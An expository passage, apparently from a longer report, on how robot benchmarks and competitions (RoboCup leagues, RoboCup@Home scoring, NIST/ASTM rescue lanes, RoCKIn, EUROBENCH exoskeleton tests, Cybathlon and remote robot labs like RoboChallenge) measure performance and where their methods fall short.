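| 2015–2016 | Teams may wear almost any jersey colour | Assuming that a colour belongs to one kind of object |
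| 2016 | An extra competition takes place in a glass hall, on artificial grass | Settings for fixed lamps, and a walk suited to carpet |

A larger field had already made the goals harder to see from many positions. B-Human, the Bremen team, stopped using the goals to locate its robots and relied on the lines on the floor instead.

Play got messier at first. B-Human's robots had detected no false balls in most games with the orange ball, but now detected several per game, because the NAO is white with round plastic parts. At RoboCup 2016, referees penalised the average team 5.8 times per game for robots that left the field because they were lost or chasing a ball that wasn't there. Röfer and colleagues give no penalty figure for earlier years, so it isn't clear how many of these penalties the new rules caused.

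In the glass hall, B-Human scored 18 goals and its seven rivals scored 17 between them. But it lost the final, which its members blame on how badly their robots walked on the artificial grass. The robots' walk still depended on the old conditions, although their vision no longer did.

The vision system was also less general than those goals suggest. The rule change had ended tuning to an orange ball, but B-Human then tuned its program to one particular black-and-white ball. To check that a round object was the ball, the program usually compared the object's black and white patches with a stored table of patterns that the official ball could show, so a football with a different design could fail the check.

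The Middle Size League has since proposed a stronger remedy. A roadmap from RoboCup (2025) would let the organisers use any ball they chose from 2026, after a year in which teams could practise with several designs. The technical committee would still supply photographs of the balls, so this wouldn't be a true held-out test, but teams would at least need a detector that can learn a new ball quickly.

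A new rule can also take years to have much effect. The Standard Platform League wanted games played in natural light from 2016 onwards, but B-Human's *RoboCup Season 2019* (2020) reports that very few were in 2017 and 2018, mostly because of the buildings. In 2019 B-Human played most of its games close to huge windows. By then its robots recognised the ball with neural networks trained on example images. When a joint lagged behind its command as a robot got up, the program now compensated with other joints, so it relied less on movements tuned to one carpet.

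RoboCup has now merged the league with identical robots into a new Humanoid Soccer League, together with the Humanoid League, whose teams used various robots. The new league held its first world event in Incheon, South Korea, in summer 2026. RoboCup's *Newsletter #1* argues that one set of rules will allow a more direct comparison of approaches. Shared rules do let teams with different robots play each other, but the differences in hardware make their software harder to compare. RoboCup's *Humanoid Soccer League* (2026) describes divisions based on robot size, and within a division a team may again win because its robots have better legs rather than better software.

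### Household tasks that change every year

RoboCup@Home began in 2006. Its robots work without remote control in a furnished flat that the teams first see when they arrive. The rule book doesn't specify the room sizes, flooring, wall colours or furniture. In one test, Cocktail Party, the robot must find guests who are waving, take their spoken drink orders and fetch the right drinks from the kitchen.

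In the first two years a robot got points only if it completed a whole test. Since 2008 the organisers have split each test into phases, and a robot has to complete one phase before it can score in the next. They also estimate how much each phase depends on each ability. If a phase worth 100 points is 70% navigation and 30% person tracking, a robot that completes it gets 70 points towards navigation and 30 towards tracking. A team's score for ability *f* is then

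$$\sigma_f = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{completed}} w_{f,p}\,M_p}{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{all}} w_{f,p}\,M_p}$$

where *M<sub>p</sub>* is the number of points for phase *p* and *w<sub>f,p</sub>* is the share that the organisers assign to the ability. These scores don't affect the ranking. The organisers use them to decide what to change next year.

Wisspeintner and colleagues, who included founders of the league, applied this method to the 2008 competition. The best finalist got all the available points for person tracking but only 3% of those for handling objects. No team scored anything for recognising gestures, and Wisspeintner and colleagues attributed this to the small number of points on offer. The organisers later changed a test so that people had to communicate with the robot from a distance, where gestures work better than speech. In 2010 the best gesture score rose from zero to 62%.

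Iocchi, Holz and colleagues (2015), in a later article also called *RoboCup@Home*, give the scores for seven years. These are some of the best scores among the finalists, as percentages of the points available:

| Ability | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | 100 | 100 | 21 | 33 | 10 | 26 | 97 |
| Person tracking | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 51 | 73 |
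| Object manipulation | 3 | 48 | 29 | 49 | 73 | 45 | 93 |
| Gesture recognition | 0 | 0 | 62 | 100 | 88 | 44 | 84 |
| Average over all abilities | 49 | 62 | 42 | 63 | 58 | 40 | 75 |

Mapping scores fell in 2010 because the organisers had moved a shopping test from the competition arena to a real shop. Person-tracking scores fell in 2012 after they added a crowd to the Follow Me test, in which a robot follows a person. Until 2008, teams chose the person, who wore special markers. From 2009 the person was a stranger, from 2010 the route lay outside the arena, and by 2012 it led through a group of people and into a lift.

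### The price of a new test

When a test changes, a lower score may mean a worse robot or a harder test. For Iocchi and colleagues, the main reason to change a test is to prevent overfitting, and they accept that scores go up and down as a result.

They nevertheless conclude that performance improved for every ability. The scores alone don't show this, because the best and average scores for person tracking and mapping were lower in 2014 than in 2008. The conclusion depends on the tests having become harder. This is very plausible for Follow Me, but nobody measured it. The league's technical committee, whose members usually belong to competing teams, judges difficulty from experience. It can say that a new version is harder than the old one, but not by how much.

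Software contests can compare results across years more easily. Iocchi and colleagues mention IWSLT, a yearly contest in speech recognition and translation that also runs systems on the test sets of earlier years. Another method is to run an old system on the new test, as DARPA did with LAGR's baseline program. Both methods are harder for @Home, because it takes down its flat after the event and teams rebuild their robots.

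The General Purpose test, which @Home introduced in 2010, partly avoids this problem. A program generates a random command by filling templates the teams haven't seen with familiar places, people and objects. The robot may be told to find an object that isn't there, in which case it should report that the object is missing. Teams can't program the whole solution in advance, and new commands drawn from the same templates would keep the difficulty roughly constant on average. The best score was 17% in the first year, peaked at 68% in a later year, and was 31% in 2014.

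That peak may partly be luck, because RoboCup@Home ran most tests only once. In 2015 Iocchi and colleagues planned more repetitions, since a team could lose all its points through a single failure. The 2026 rules largely achieve this by dropping the elimination stages, which had limited how many runs weaker teams got, and having every team attempt the same four tasks each day. But the rules also encourage teams to improve during the week. If a robot fails on Monday and succeeds on Wednesday, the organisers can't tell from the scores whether its program improved or it was just luckier.

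### A rescue lane that anyone can build

RoboCup's rescue competition grew around arenas that NIST designed. RoboCup (2021) describes a 400-square-metre maze where ground and aerial robots search for simulated victims and draw maps. NIST uses such competitions to refine test apparatus, then validates it in exercises at emergency crews' training sites. ASTM International, a standards organisation, turns the results into standard test methods. It had 15 for response robots in 2016 and was doubling that number, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *ASTM Increasing Response Robot Test Methods* (2016).

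One of these methods, ASTM E2829, tests whether a robot can sustain its speed. The course is a 24-metre straight line marked with a rope, with two obstacles, one 3 metres from each end. The obstacles are 1.2 metres wide and can be cones or crates. The robot drives forward with the line between its wheels or tracks, goes round the obstacle and returns to the line. The tester circles each successful lap on a form and crosses out each faulty one.

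The form from NIST (2021) has room for 30 laps and gives a rule for claiming 80% reliability with 80% confidence. A robot needs at least 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with one fault or 30 with three.

To see where these numbers come from, take a robot that completes exactly 80% of its laps. The chance that it makes at most *c* faults in *n* laps is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.2^{k}\, 0.8^{\,n-k}$$

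For 80% confidence, a robot that completes 80% of its laps without a fault must have no more than a 20% chance of passing. Its chance is about 11% if the test allows no faults in 10 laps, 7% with at most one in 20 and 12% with at most three in 30. Allowing one more fault in any of these cases would push it over 20%. If a tester starts with 10 laps and extends to 20 and then 30 when the robot hasn't passed yet, its overall chance of passing is about 19.5%, still within the limit.

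This is less strict than the 95% interval in the first section, which put the lower end for 10 successes out of 10 at 72%. A short test is also more likely to fail a good robot. A robot that completes 95% of its laps has only a 60% chance of finishing 10 without a fault, but a 94% chance of passing the 30-lap test. A manufacturer that is confident in its robot should therefore ask for the longer test.

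NIST says results from its standard tests can be directly compared even when they come from different sites and times. This is the tests' main advantage over a single venue. A fire brigade with a car park, a rope and four crates can repeat a manufacturer's test without waiting for next year's competition. NIST also wants the apparatus for its drone tests to be inexpensive and easy to build in any country.

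Copies built from a published plan can still behave differently, as teams in DARPA's walking programme found with their supposedly identical boards. A rope and two cones leave less room for such differences than a board of artificial rocks, though wet tarmac and dry concrete could still give different speeds. Anyone can also practise on the lane, but this matters less than in a football match because the lane tests only how well a robot and its driver hold a course at speed, and practice improves that skill.

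A manufacturer could fit fast wheels for this lane and different ones for the stairs, so slides by NIST require the robot to keep one configuration for the whole set of tests, usually more than 20. They also call for expert operators, who work out of sight and hearing of the robot. Using experts makes operator mistakes less likely to hide what the robot can do, as they did at the DARPA Robotics Challenge. The expert's score then counts as 100% when judging other operators on the same robot.

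A robot that passes every lane separately may still fail when it has to do two things at once. NIST (2022) therefore combines the apparatus after the single tests, for example by having the robot reach for objects while standing on sloping ramps.

### Separate scores for tasks and functions

In @Home it was harder to find out why a robot had failed. Iocchi and colleagues admitted that neither they nor the teams could tell which ability was at fault. Navigation scores were misleadingly low because robots could earn some of the points only after completing another task. A robot that drove well but couldn't pick up a cup therefore lost navigation points.

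RoCKIn, a European project that built on @Home, responded by testing functions separately. *Competitions for Benchmarking* (Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2015) describes its first competition, held in Toulouse in November 2014. In a task benchmark, the robot does a whole job, such as bringing an elderly woman called Granny Annie what she asks for. Judges mark each achievement yes or no, and break ties by penalties and then by time. In a functionality benchmark, the organisers remove as much of the rest of the job as they can. For example, to test object recognition, they first put the robot in front of the table, so it can't lose points by failing to drive there.

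The speech test shows how this separation can reveal which part of a command a robot gets wrong. Robots heard commands such as "put the jar on the table", both as recordings and from one person who spoke to every team. The organisers scored the action ("put") separately from its arguments (the jar and the table). The best team got the action right 62% to 76% of the time over four runs, but the arguments only 3% to 28% of the time. A robot with these scores often recognises that it has been told to put something somewhere, but not what or where. The task benchmark would record only that the robot hadn't understood the command, so the robot's developers wouldn't know which part to fix.

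The function scores were still rough. In the object recognition test, each run used ten objects and the best of four runs counted. The winner had an accuracy of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.80, a difference of one object. Amigoni and colleagues say the data from Toulouse weren't enough for statistical analysis. Data collection improved during the event, from complete logs for 10 of 23 runs on the first day to 20 of 22 on the last.

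Testing functions separately can't replace testing the whole task either. Wisspeintner and colleagues point out that the best solution to one problem may not work once a team combines it with the other parts of a robot. A very accurate object recogniser is of little use if it takes so much computing power that the robot can't steer. For this reason, RoCKIn needed both function and task benchmarks.

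RoCKIn also reversed @Home's approach to the flat. Its rule books specified the walls, the furniture and even the plants so that other laboratories could build the same test bed, but deliberately left some details open, such as a robot's sensors. If an ability shows up in the specified flat and again in setups that differ in those details, Amigoni and colleagues would call it stable. The European Robotics League later held recurring competitions with both kinds of benchmark (Basiri, Piazza and colleagues, 2019) and certified test beds for them. A certified test bed is less accessible than NIST's rope, which anyone can lay out, but more accessible than RoboCup's hall, which exists for a week. It costs far more than the rope but can test a whole household task.

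### Engineering for the event

Wisspeintner and colleagues themselves wrote that football's nearly fixed rules and conditions led to over-specialised solutions, a common complaint about competitions. In the Middle Size League, all the teams had quickly settled on much the same hardware, with a camera that could see in all directions and wheels that could drive in any direction. Average play improved at once, but the design might be useless outside a football field.

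They replied that @Home puts each robot through many different tests and changes them every year, which puts specialised solutions at a disadvantage. DARPA later relied on a similar idea when it changed venues in the Subterranean Challenge. The best evidence for their claim comes from surprises, because nobody can prepare for them. @Home normally avoids glass walls, which are hard for a robot's sensors to detect. In 2012 the restaurant test took place in a building that had them, and Iocchi and colleagues report that every participating team coped.

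The reply has limits, however. Teams know about most rule changes in advance, so they can design their robots for next year's event, as B-Human did with its table of ball patterns. The organisers also rule out some difficulties. By 2015 @Home had no stairs or uneven floors, and people in most tests behaved predictably. Yearly changes therefore push teams to build robots that can handle more of the kinds of variety the organisers include, but reveal little about how those robots would handle other kinds.

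B-Human had won many titles with the NAO robot. The merger of the football leagues gave the team a test it hadn't chosen: whether its skill would carry over to another robot. In March 2026 it entered the Humanoid Soccer League at the German Open with a new robot and won both the middle and the large division, according to DFKI's *B-Human wins the RoboCup German Open 2026 in the Humanoid Soccer League* (2026). The result would be hard to explain if the team were only good at handling the NAO, but it comes from a single national tournament, and the new robot may have been better than its rivals'.

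Yearly changes also make it harder for newcomers to compete. According to the RoCKIn page on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, entering a competition takes more effort as it matures, which can keep new teams out. In 2014, a new team in the Standard Platform League could start by detecting an orange ball. A team that joined in 2019 needed a vision system that could handle sunlight and a plan for corner kicks before it could hope to win.

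## EUROBENCH and Cybathlon: testing exoskeletons, prostheses and humanoids

An exoskeleton is a frame with motors or springs that a person wears to walk, stand or lift with less effort. A prosthesis replaces a missing limb. Both work only when someone wears them, so every score measures the device and the wearer together. DARPA's Robotics Challenge had a milder form of this problem, because its scores depended partly on the robots' remote operators. The wearer of an exoskeleton also supplies balance and muscle power, and can get hurt if the machine falls.

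EUROBENCH, an EU project that ran from 2018 to 2022, built laboratories that measure small parts of a movement, such as how far a person sways after a push. Cybathlon, which ETH Zurich first held in 2016, is by contrast a set of races in which people with disabilities use assistive devices to do everyday tasks.

### Separating the device from the person

Suppose Anna climbs a flight of stairs in 60 seconds in exoskeleton A, and Ben takes 80 seconds in exoskeleton B. A may be the better machine, or Anna may be stronger. A simple model of the time *t* that person *p* takes in device *d* is

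$$t_{pd} = \mu + P_p + D_d + F_{pd} + \varepsilon$$

where *μ* is the overall average, *P* is how much slower or faster this person generally is, *D* is the effect of the device, *F* is how well this device happens to suit this person, and *ε* is the noise from one attempt to the next. Comparing Anna in A with Ben in B mixes all of these. If Anna climbs in both devices, the difference between her times is

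$$t_{pA} - t_{pB} = (D_A - D_B) + (F_{pA} - F_{pB}) + \text{noise}$$

Her general strength has dropped out. The fit hasn't, so the test still needs a good number of people.

Anna also changes between the two climbs, because by the second she has had practice and is more tired. The usual remedy is a randomised crossover, in which everyone tries both devices in random order. Rodríguez-Fernández, Lobo-Prat and colleagues (2025) compared the ABLE exoskeleton with conventional leg braces this way in *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability*. Ten people with complete spinal cord injuries had ten sessions of training and assessment with each device. This is a much fairer comparison than a race between two wearers, but it takes 20 sessions per patient.

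Most exoskeleton studies allow much less practice, and the amount varies widely. *Training and Familiarization with Industrial Exoskeletons* lists laboratory studies that gave people about two minutes, others that gave two hours, and a field study that gave several days. An exoskeleton that feels awkward for an hour and then works very well would score badly after two minutes' practice.

A fixed task can also be too easy for some people to show whether a device helps. An earlier study gave all 12 participants the same 11-kilogram load, and six showed no sign of fatigue. So in *A method to quantify the reduction of back and hip muscle fatigue*, van Sluijs, Rodriguez-Cianca and colleagues (2023) fitted the load to each person when they tested the LiftSuit, a vest with elastic bands that supports the back. On a first visit, 14 people leaned forward at 45 degrees for 90 seconds while holding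 a box that weighed 20% of their body weight. For the second visit, the researchers raised the load to 25% for five people whose back muscles hadn't tired enough, and cut it to 15% for one. Each person then held the box with and without the suit, in random order.

The suit reduced activity in the upper back muscles by 33%, and the buttock muscles tired significantly more slowly. Because the load varied with the person, these results show how much the suit helps people working near their own limit. The benefit might be different in a warehouse where everybody lifts the same 15-kilogram crate. The lead author also worked for Auxivo, which makes the suit, although the measurements took place at EUROBENCH's facility.

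### EUROBENCH's charge against competitions

CORDIS's *EUropean ROBotic framework for bipedal locomotion bENCHmarking*, the last periodic report of the EUROBENCH project, says that competitions can hardly describe a performance in enough detail to identify its technical causes. If an exoskeleton and its wearer fail on a staircase, the cause may be a weak knee motor, a program that detects each step too late, or a nervous wearer. A pass-or-fail score is the same in all three cases. RoCKIn had answered a similar complaint by scoring single functions separately. EUROBENCH presented its tests as a complement to competitions that could help explain their results.

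The project set up two facilities, one for wearable robots at the Hospital Los Madroños in Brunete, near Madrid, and one for humanoids at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa. PAL Robotics supplied the Genoa facility with a REEM-C humanoid as its standard robot, so a team could test a walking program without bringing its own robot, much as in LAGR.

In a first open call, EUROBENCH funded 17 outside projects to build test benches or work out methods, rather than designing all the tests itself. A second call paid for outside teams to try the results, and CORDIS describes this use as free of charge. *Making Bipedal Robot Experiments Reproducible and Comparable* (Remazeilles, Dominguez and colleagues, 2022) reports about 30 protocols, each with a test bench and a way of scoring. People in exoskeletons walk on slopes, on irregular ground, with crutches or through narrow spaces. Humanoids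 open doors, push trolleys and try to stay upright on a moving floor.

Paying outsiders gave the project a lot of variety quickly, but it also meant that dozens of groups used different sensors, file formats and programming languages.

### From raw data to a performance indicator

Remazeilles and colleagues solved this by leaving each group's program alone and standardising what goes into it and what comes out. For a person who walks up a ramp in an exoskeleton, the method works like this:

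1. The experimenter follows a written protocol, which covers the task, the equipment, who may take part, the procedure and the scores to calculate. One file records the *condition*, such as the angle of the ramp, and another describes the participant.
2. The participant walks up the ramp once, which counts as one *run*. The sensors record *raw data* in whatever format their manufacturer uses.
3. A preparation program turns these into *preprocessed data*, which have the same layout and units for every brand of sensor. Measurements over time go into a plain table with a time on each line. The file name gives the participant, the condition, the run and the type of data.
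4. A scoring program reads the files for this one run and calculates the *performance indicators* without any human intervention. If the data show 18 steps in 10 seconds, for example, the cadence is 18 × 60/10 = 108 steps per minute.
5. The program writes each indicator to its own file, with a label for its type. Cadence is a single number, while the durations of the phases of a step form a list.
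6. The system repeats steps 4 and 5 for every run, condition and participant.

Each scoring program comes in a container, a software package that includes everything the program needs to run on another computer. Its developers also supply a sample input with the correct output, and an automatic test checks that the program still produces that output whenever somebody changes the code. Contributors could therefore write in Python, Octave, MATLAB or C++ without making the scores depend on one laboratory's computer.

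This makes the calculation repeatable, which is less than the word "reproducible" in the paper's title may suggest. Remazeilles and colleagues use the word to mean getting the same result from the same code and data, not agreement between separate experiments. Two laboratories that share a file will now calculate the same cadence from it, but their own tests of the same exoskeleton may still give different results because one of them strapped it on more tightly or placed the sensors a little higher.

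Even when two laboratories try to match their set-ups, some differences remain. *User-centered design of a personal-use exoskeleton* describes a study in which two centres intended to use identical set-ups. Patients practised on different doors and lifts, and the therapists differed in their experience with the device, which may have made some of them less willing to let patients try a skill alone.

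The 2022 method also did not provide the comparison a buyer would want. It scored single runs, and experimenters had to combine the scores themselves, including those from runs with and without an exoskeleton. Remazeilles and colleagues left it to future work to standardize how scores are combined across people with different abilities. In terms of the model above, the software calculated *t* for each person and device, but there was not yet an agreed way to calculate *D* from those values. Some indicators were lists or whole matrices, which have no obvious "higher" or "lower" values.

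### BenchBalance: pushes with a measured force

A push is a natural test of balance, but people can't easily push twice in the same way. *Development and Evaluation of BenchBalance* (Bayón, Delgado-Oleas and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that measures each push while leaving the pushing to a person. The experimenter pushes with a 1.2-kilogram hand-held device that contains a force sensor, and the participant wears a vest with 30 sensors that detect where the push lands.

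The experimenter pushes in eight places at two strengths, which makes 16 conditions. A light push must peak at 8% of the combined weight of the person and the exoskeleton, and a hard one at 16%, give or take 2 percentage points. Every push must last between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds and land within 30 degrees of straight on. The software flags pushes outside these limits, and the experimenter repeats them until each condition has five good ones.

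These tolerances are fairly wide. An acceptable light push can peak anywhere from 6% to 10% of the combined weight, so one can be two-thirds harder than another. If the harder push also lasts 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2, it delivers about four times the impulse (force multiplied by time), assuming the force rises and falls in the same way. Averaging five pushes helps, unless one experimenter habitually pushes for longer than another.

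BenchBalance has two indicators. Body sway is the largest angle by which the centre of mass of the person and exoskeleton tips from the vertical:

$$q_{\text{sway}} = \arctan\frac{x}{y}$$

where *x* is how far the centre of mass has moved forwards or sideways and *y* is its height. A centre of mass 1 metre up that moves 5 centimetres gives a sway of about 2.9 degrees. Recovery time runs until the sway has slowed to under 0.86 degrees per second for at least half a second.

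Bayón and colleagues tried the system on one healthy woman, with and without an exoskeleton called H2, which had its motors off. Harder pushes made her sway further and recover more slowly in most conditions, and wearing the exoskeleton generally had the same effect. This shows that the indicators respond to large differences, but not that they can rank two working exoskeletons. A test with one participant also can't show how much people vary.

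Pushes from behind exposed a weakness in the sway score. Without the exoskeleton, the woman bent forwards at the waist and her centre of mass moved forwards. With it, she also bent her knees, and the exoskeleton's mass may have sat behind her, so their combined centre of mass didn't move far forwards. A low sway score normally means good balance, but here it partly reflected a different way of staying upright. Bayón and colleagues acknowledge that their two indicators can't distinguish between such strategies.

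The most direct measure of balance would be the hardest push that a person wearing an exoskeleton can withstand without falling. Bayón and colleagues rejected it because pushing people until they fall is unsafe. DARPA could let robots fall in Pomona because nobody was inside them.

### STEPbySTEP: an adjustable staircase

Caimmi, Maugliani and colleagues (2025) report in *Design and showcase of a stairs-based testbed* that most earlier stair tests of exoskeletons were small and used stairs of no standard size. Their project, STEPbySTEP, built a five-step staircase on a lifting table, which can change the height of the steps from 11 centimetres to over a metre. Plates in the steps measure the force under each foot, and sensors in the handrails measure how hard the wearer pulls or leans on them.

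They tried three exoskeletons, each with a different protocol.

TWIN is a leg exoskeleton for people with spinal cord injuries. A healthy person wore it to climb stairs with steps 11 centimetres high, and then 17. The timing of the wearer's steps hardly changed, but the front thigh muscles worked harder on the higher stairs. The wearer leaned on a handrail on one side and a cane on the other, and nobody measured the force on the cane. The data therefore can't show how much of the climbing the exoskeleton did and how much the wearer's arms did.

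BELK is a motorised knee brace for patients recovering from surgery or living with a neurological condition. The test was mainly of a program that uses the knee's angle to divide each step into phases. Caimmi and colleagues had trained the program on 34 trials by five people without exoskeletons, and judged that it also worked on someone wearing BELK. But they compared its output for the BELK wearer with hand-labelled phases from someone who wasn't wearing an exoskeleton. This comparison is enough to show that the phases look plausible, but not to calculate an error rate.

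XSPINE is an exoskeleton that supports the back. Six volunteers went up and down stairs with and without it while listening to speech sounds and saying whether each matched the one before. A device that takes a lot of attention should make people slower or less accurate at this task. Average response time was 1,128 milliseconds without XSPINE and 1,072 with it, while average errors rose from 0.3 to 1.7. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Caimmi and colleagues suggest that wearing the exoskeleton doesn't seem to affect mental workload.

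The data don't support much confidence in that. With six people, a difference needs a *t* value of about 2.57 to be significant at the 5% level. The rise in errors reached only 2.0, but it was more than fivefold, which is large enough to justify a larger test. The protocol also puts the run without the exoskeleton first, so the faster responses with XSPINE may come from practice. Van Sluijs and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising the order.

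Forces and reaction times also can't show whether people would want to wear a device. To assess this, EUROBENCH had a protocol called EXPERIENCE, which combines heart rate, breathing and skin response with a 132-item questionnaire. Some items repeat others in different words to check whether people answer consistently. Camardella, Lippi and colleagues (2024), in *User-centered evaluation of the Wearable Walker lower limb exoskeleton*, used the protocol in Brunete with five healthy people. They report that the wearers rated the exoskeleton well and that it didn't significantly increase stress. But the protocol compares 16 minutes of assisted walking with sitting and standing still, so a faster heart rate could come from the exoskeleton or just from walking.

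| Device | Wearers | Test | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2, motors off | 1 | Pushes | No exoskeleton |
| TWIN | 1 | Forces and muscle activity on stairs | A different step height |
| BELK | Healthy users | Phases of each step on stairs | Steps without an exoskeleton |
| XSPINE | 6 | Sound task on stairs | No exoskeleton |
| LiftSuit | 14 | Leaning forward with a load | No exoskeleton |
| Wearable Walker | 5 | Body signals and questionnaire | Sitting and standing |

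These four studies covered six devices, but none tested two exoskeletons with the same protocol. Caimmi and colleagues admit that their results therefore can't show the strengths or weaknesses of any device. All the wearers were also healthy. That is reasonable for the LiftSuit, which is for people at work, but TWIN's intended users can't move their legs the way its test wearer could. The studies are good evidence that the benches work and can detect differences, but they don't yet provide the comparison between devices that the project was meant to make possible.

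### Cybathlon: a race in the device

Cybathlon focuses on the users whom the laboratory tests left out. Its competitors, known as pilots, have disabilities, and each discipline has its own rules about which people and devices may enter. The latest edition took place in Kloten, near Zurich, from 25 to 27 October 2024. ETH Board's *Seeing-eye canes and robotic guide dogs* (2024) reports that 67 teams from 24 countries took part. Some competed from hubs abroad.

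The 2024 Cybathlon had eight disciplines. Six were for prosthetic arms, prosthetic legs, exoskeletons, wheelchairs, bicycles pedalled with electrically stimulated muscles, and computer games controlled by thought. The other two, for visual aids and assistance robots, were new. According to Swisstech's *Cybathlon 2024* (2024), pilots tied shoelaces with a prosthetic arm, balanced on rocks with a prosthetic leg and crossed uneven ground in an exoskeleton.

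The rule book describes each task in detail, so teams can build and train for it. CYBATHLON (2021) announced that the 2024 event would be less predictable than earlier editions. For example, wheelchair pilots would not know in advance the order of steps of different heights. This makes it harder to rehearse a fixed sequence of moves, though a team could still practise each step height separately.

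The German Aerospace Center (DLR) won the assistance robot race with its robot EDAN and the pilot Mattias Atzenhofer, according to DLR's *RM team wins assistance robot race at Cybathlon 2024* (2024). The team REHAB TECH LEG won the prosthetic leg race. Rolf Schoch won silver in both the exoskeleton and wheelchair races, with two different teams, according to OST (2024), a Swiss university of applied sciences.

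Schoch's medals illustrate the problem with scoring a person and a device together. The results could mean that both teams built excellent machines or that Schoch is an unusually good pilot. To find out, the organisers would need Schoch and a rival pilot to swap exoskeletons. That would be hard to do fairly, since exoskeletons need fitting to the wearer and the pilots have trained with their own.

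Cybathlon scores pilots on whether they complete a task and how long they take. Remazeilles and colleagues object that such scores are too crude to characterise a device precisely. But the scores do show, as the tests in Brunete did not, whether a person with a disability can get through a whole everyday task with the device. The pilot has to do this in public on a fixed date, so a developer can't choose the best of 20 takes, as in a promotional video. The time doesn't show how many months the pilot trained, how much of the effort came from the pilot's arms, or whether the device hurts after an hour.

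The juries' choices suggest that the fastest device isn't always the most useful. Sight Guide's team members at SDR report that it came third in the race for visual aids but won the jury's prize for innovation and usability. EDAN won the assistance robot race, but the jury award for user-friendly and practical design went to the team from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH, 2024). A jury's view of usability is subjective, but it adds information that race times don't provide.

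Organisers can also narrow what a time measures by switching off parts of the device. In September 2026, a contest in Hangzhou, China, included a race for wheelchairs that the user steers by brain signals. *2026全球脑机接口×医保创新场景大赛圆满落幕* (Fan Xiaoli, 2026) reports that the winner finished in 2 minutes 16 seconds, 17 seconds ahead of second place. The rules kept some of the wheelchair's laser obstacle avoidance and map navigation switched off. This makes the time a better measure of the brain control but a worse measure of the wheelchair a customer would use, which has those aids.

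### After the money ran out

EUROBENCH received a grant of €8 million, according to the coordinator's CV in CSIC's *The BioRobotics Group*. The facilities, software and database were meant to support themselves after the project by charging per use. Tecnalia, which led the software work, wrote of reaching beyond the European Commission's support. But at the project's final meeting in June 2022, the team was still planning to apply for more European grants, according to Exoskeleton Report's *EUROBENCH Summit 2022 Recap*.

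No public record has turned up showing that either facility had a paying customer, or that anyone used the shared database to compare devices after the project ended. Companies may have paid for tests and kept the results private. The coordinator's CV lists research projects running as late as 2028, but no new grant for the facilities. The papers by van Sluijs, Camardella, Caimmi and their colleagues all appeared after the project ended, but they report work that EUROBENCH had supported.

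Caimmi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the staircase was still available in Brunete. The coordinator's group has moved to another institute but has continued to publish on benchmarking, including a 2025 paper on ankle exoskeletons on irregular ground. However, there is no evidence of regular use by outsiders.

One likely reason is that the project offered something its customers didn't urgently need. According to Exoskeleton Report's account of the final meeting, safety testing matters far more than performance testing for bringing a product to market, because certification requires it. A manufacturer has to show that its exoskeleton is safe, but it can usually sell it without showing that it beats a competitor's, and may prefer not to know whether it does. Free tests attract users during a project, but somebody has to pay the staff when the grant ends, and evaluators of AI agents face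 the same problem.

The Italian Institute of Technology now sells a testing service closer to what manufacturers need. Through TEF-Health, a European network of test facilities for health technology, it offers tests of exoskeletons and prostheses with motion cameras, an instrumented treadmill and force plates, along with help in meeting safety standards. TEF-Health's listing *Testing of robotic prostheses and rehabilitation exoskeletons* doesn't mention EUROBENCH. Small companies get large discounts or, under some calls, free tests, so the service also depends on public money.

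Cybathlon has also lost its host. CYBATHLON announces that the project at ETH Zurich has ended and that the university is talking to organisations that might take over. The next edition may take place in Asia in 2028. A new host would need a hall, staff and sponsors, but it could start from the existing rule books.

The parts of EUROBENCH that need the least upkeep may last longest. The project put its scoring programs online for anyone to download, and Bayón and colleagues published enough detail for others to build their own BenchBalance. The project also produced a pre-standard, CWA 17664, for testing how people walk on uneven ground in wearable devices. A laboratory can use the pre-standard on its own site, as it can with NIST's rope and cones.

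## Robot laboratories used over the internet: the Real Robot Challenge, TOTO and RoboChallenge

A team that wanted to use EUROBENCH's exoskeleton laboratory had to bring its device to Brunete. A policy for a robot arm is only software, so a host can keep the arms, tables and crockery in one building and let outsiders run their policies there over the internet. DARPA had tested code on its own robots in LAGR, but only for eight teams that it paid. Later hosts opened their robots to outsiders much more widely.

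### Two forerunners

The Real Robot Challenge, which Bauer, Wüthrich and colleagues described in 2022, used the TriFinger, a robot with three fingers that move a cube around a small arena. Teams sent in code, and a scheduling program ran it automatically on robots at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. According to Gao and colleagues, the institute had eight of these robots. It gave every team the same goals and assigned the code to robots at random.

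Random assignment helps because no two robots are exactly alike. If one of the eight had a weak motor and one team always ran on that robot, only that team's results would suffer. With random assignment, the weak motor affects every team about equally often, so it becomes noise that shrinks as the number of runs grows. Teams also can't tune their code to the quirks of a particular robot. Gao and colleagues report that the robots ran for hundreds of hours with very few failures. The choice of task probably helped, since a cube that stays within the fingers' reach doesn't need a person to put it back.

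Train Offline, Test Online (TOTO), which Zhou, Dean and colleagues presented in 2023, added training data to remote testing. Many robot policies learn from recordings of a person guiding a robot through the task, and a group without a robot can't make these recordings. TOTO published recordings of its two tasks, scooping and pouring, and tested policies trained on them using its own robot arms. The tests included objects, positions and lighting that weren't in the recordings. Five institutions contributed the first entries.

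Handling a cube, a scoop and a cup is a very small part of what people want robot arms to do. RoboChallenge, which opened in October 2025, tests a much wider range of tasks.

### Ten robots and 30 tasks

Staff at Dexmal, a Chinese robotics company, built RoboChallenge with two people from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They started with ten robots of four types:

- the UR5, a single industrial arm
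- the Franka Panda, a single arm with seven joints
- the ARX-5, a cheaper arm mounted on a table
- the Cobot Magic Aloha, a pair of arms on a moving platform

RoboChallenge's organizers chose robot models that many laboratories already use and that the manufacturers would still be selling in a few years, so that they could buy identical replacements. The ARX-5 and the Aloha break down much more often than the others but cost far less. When a robot fails during an evaluation, staff stop the job, repair the robot and resume.

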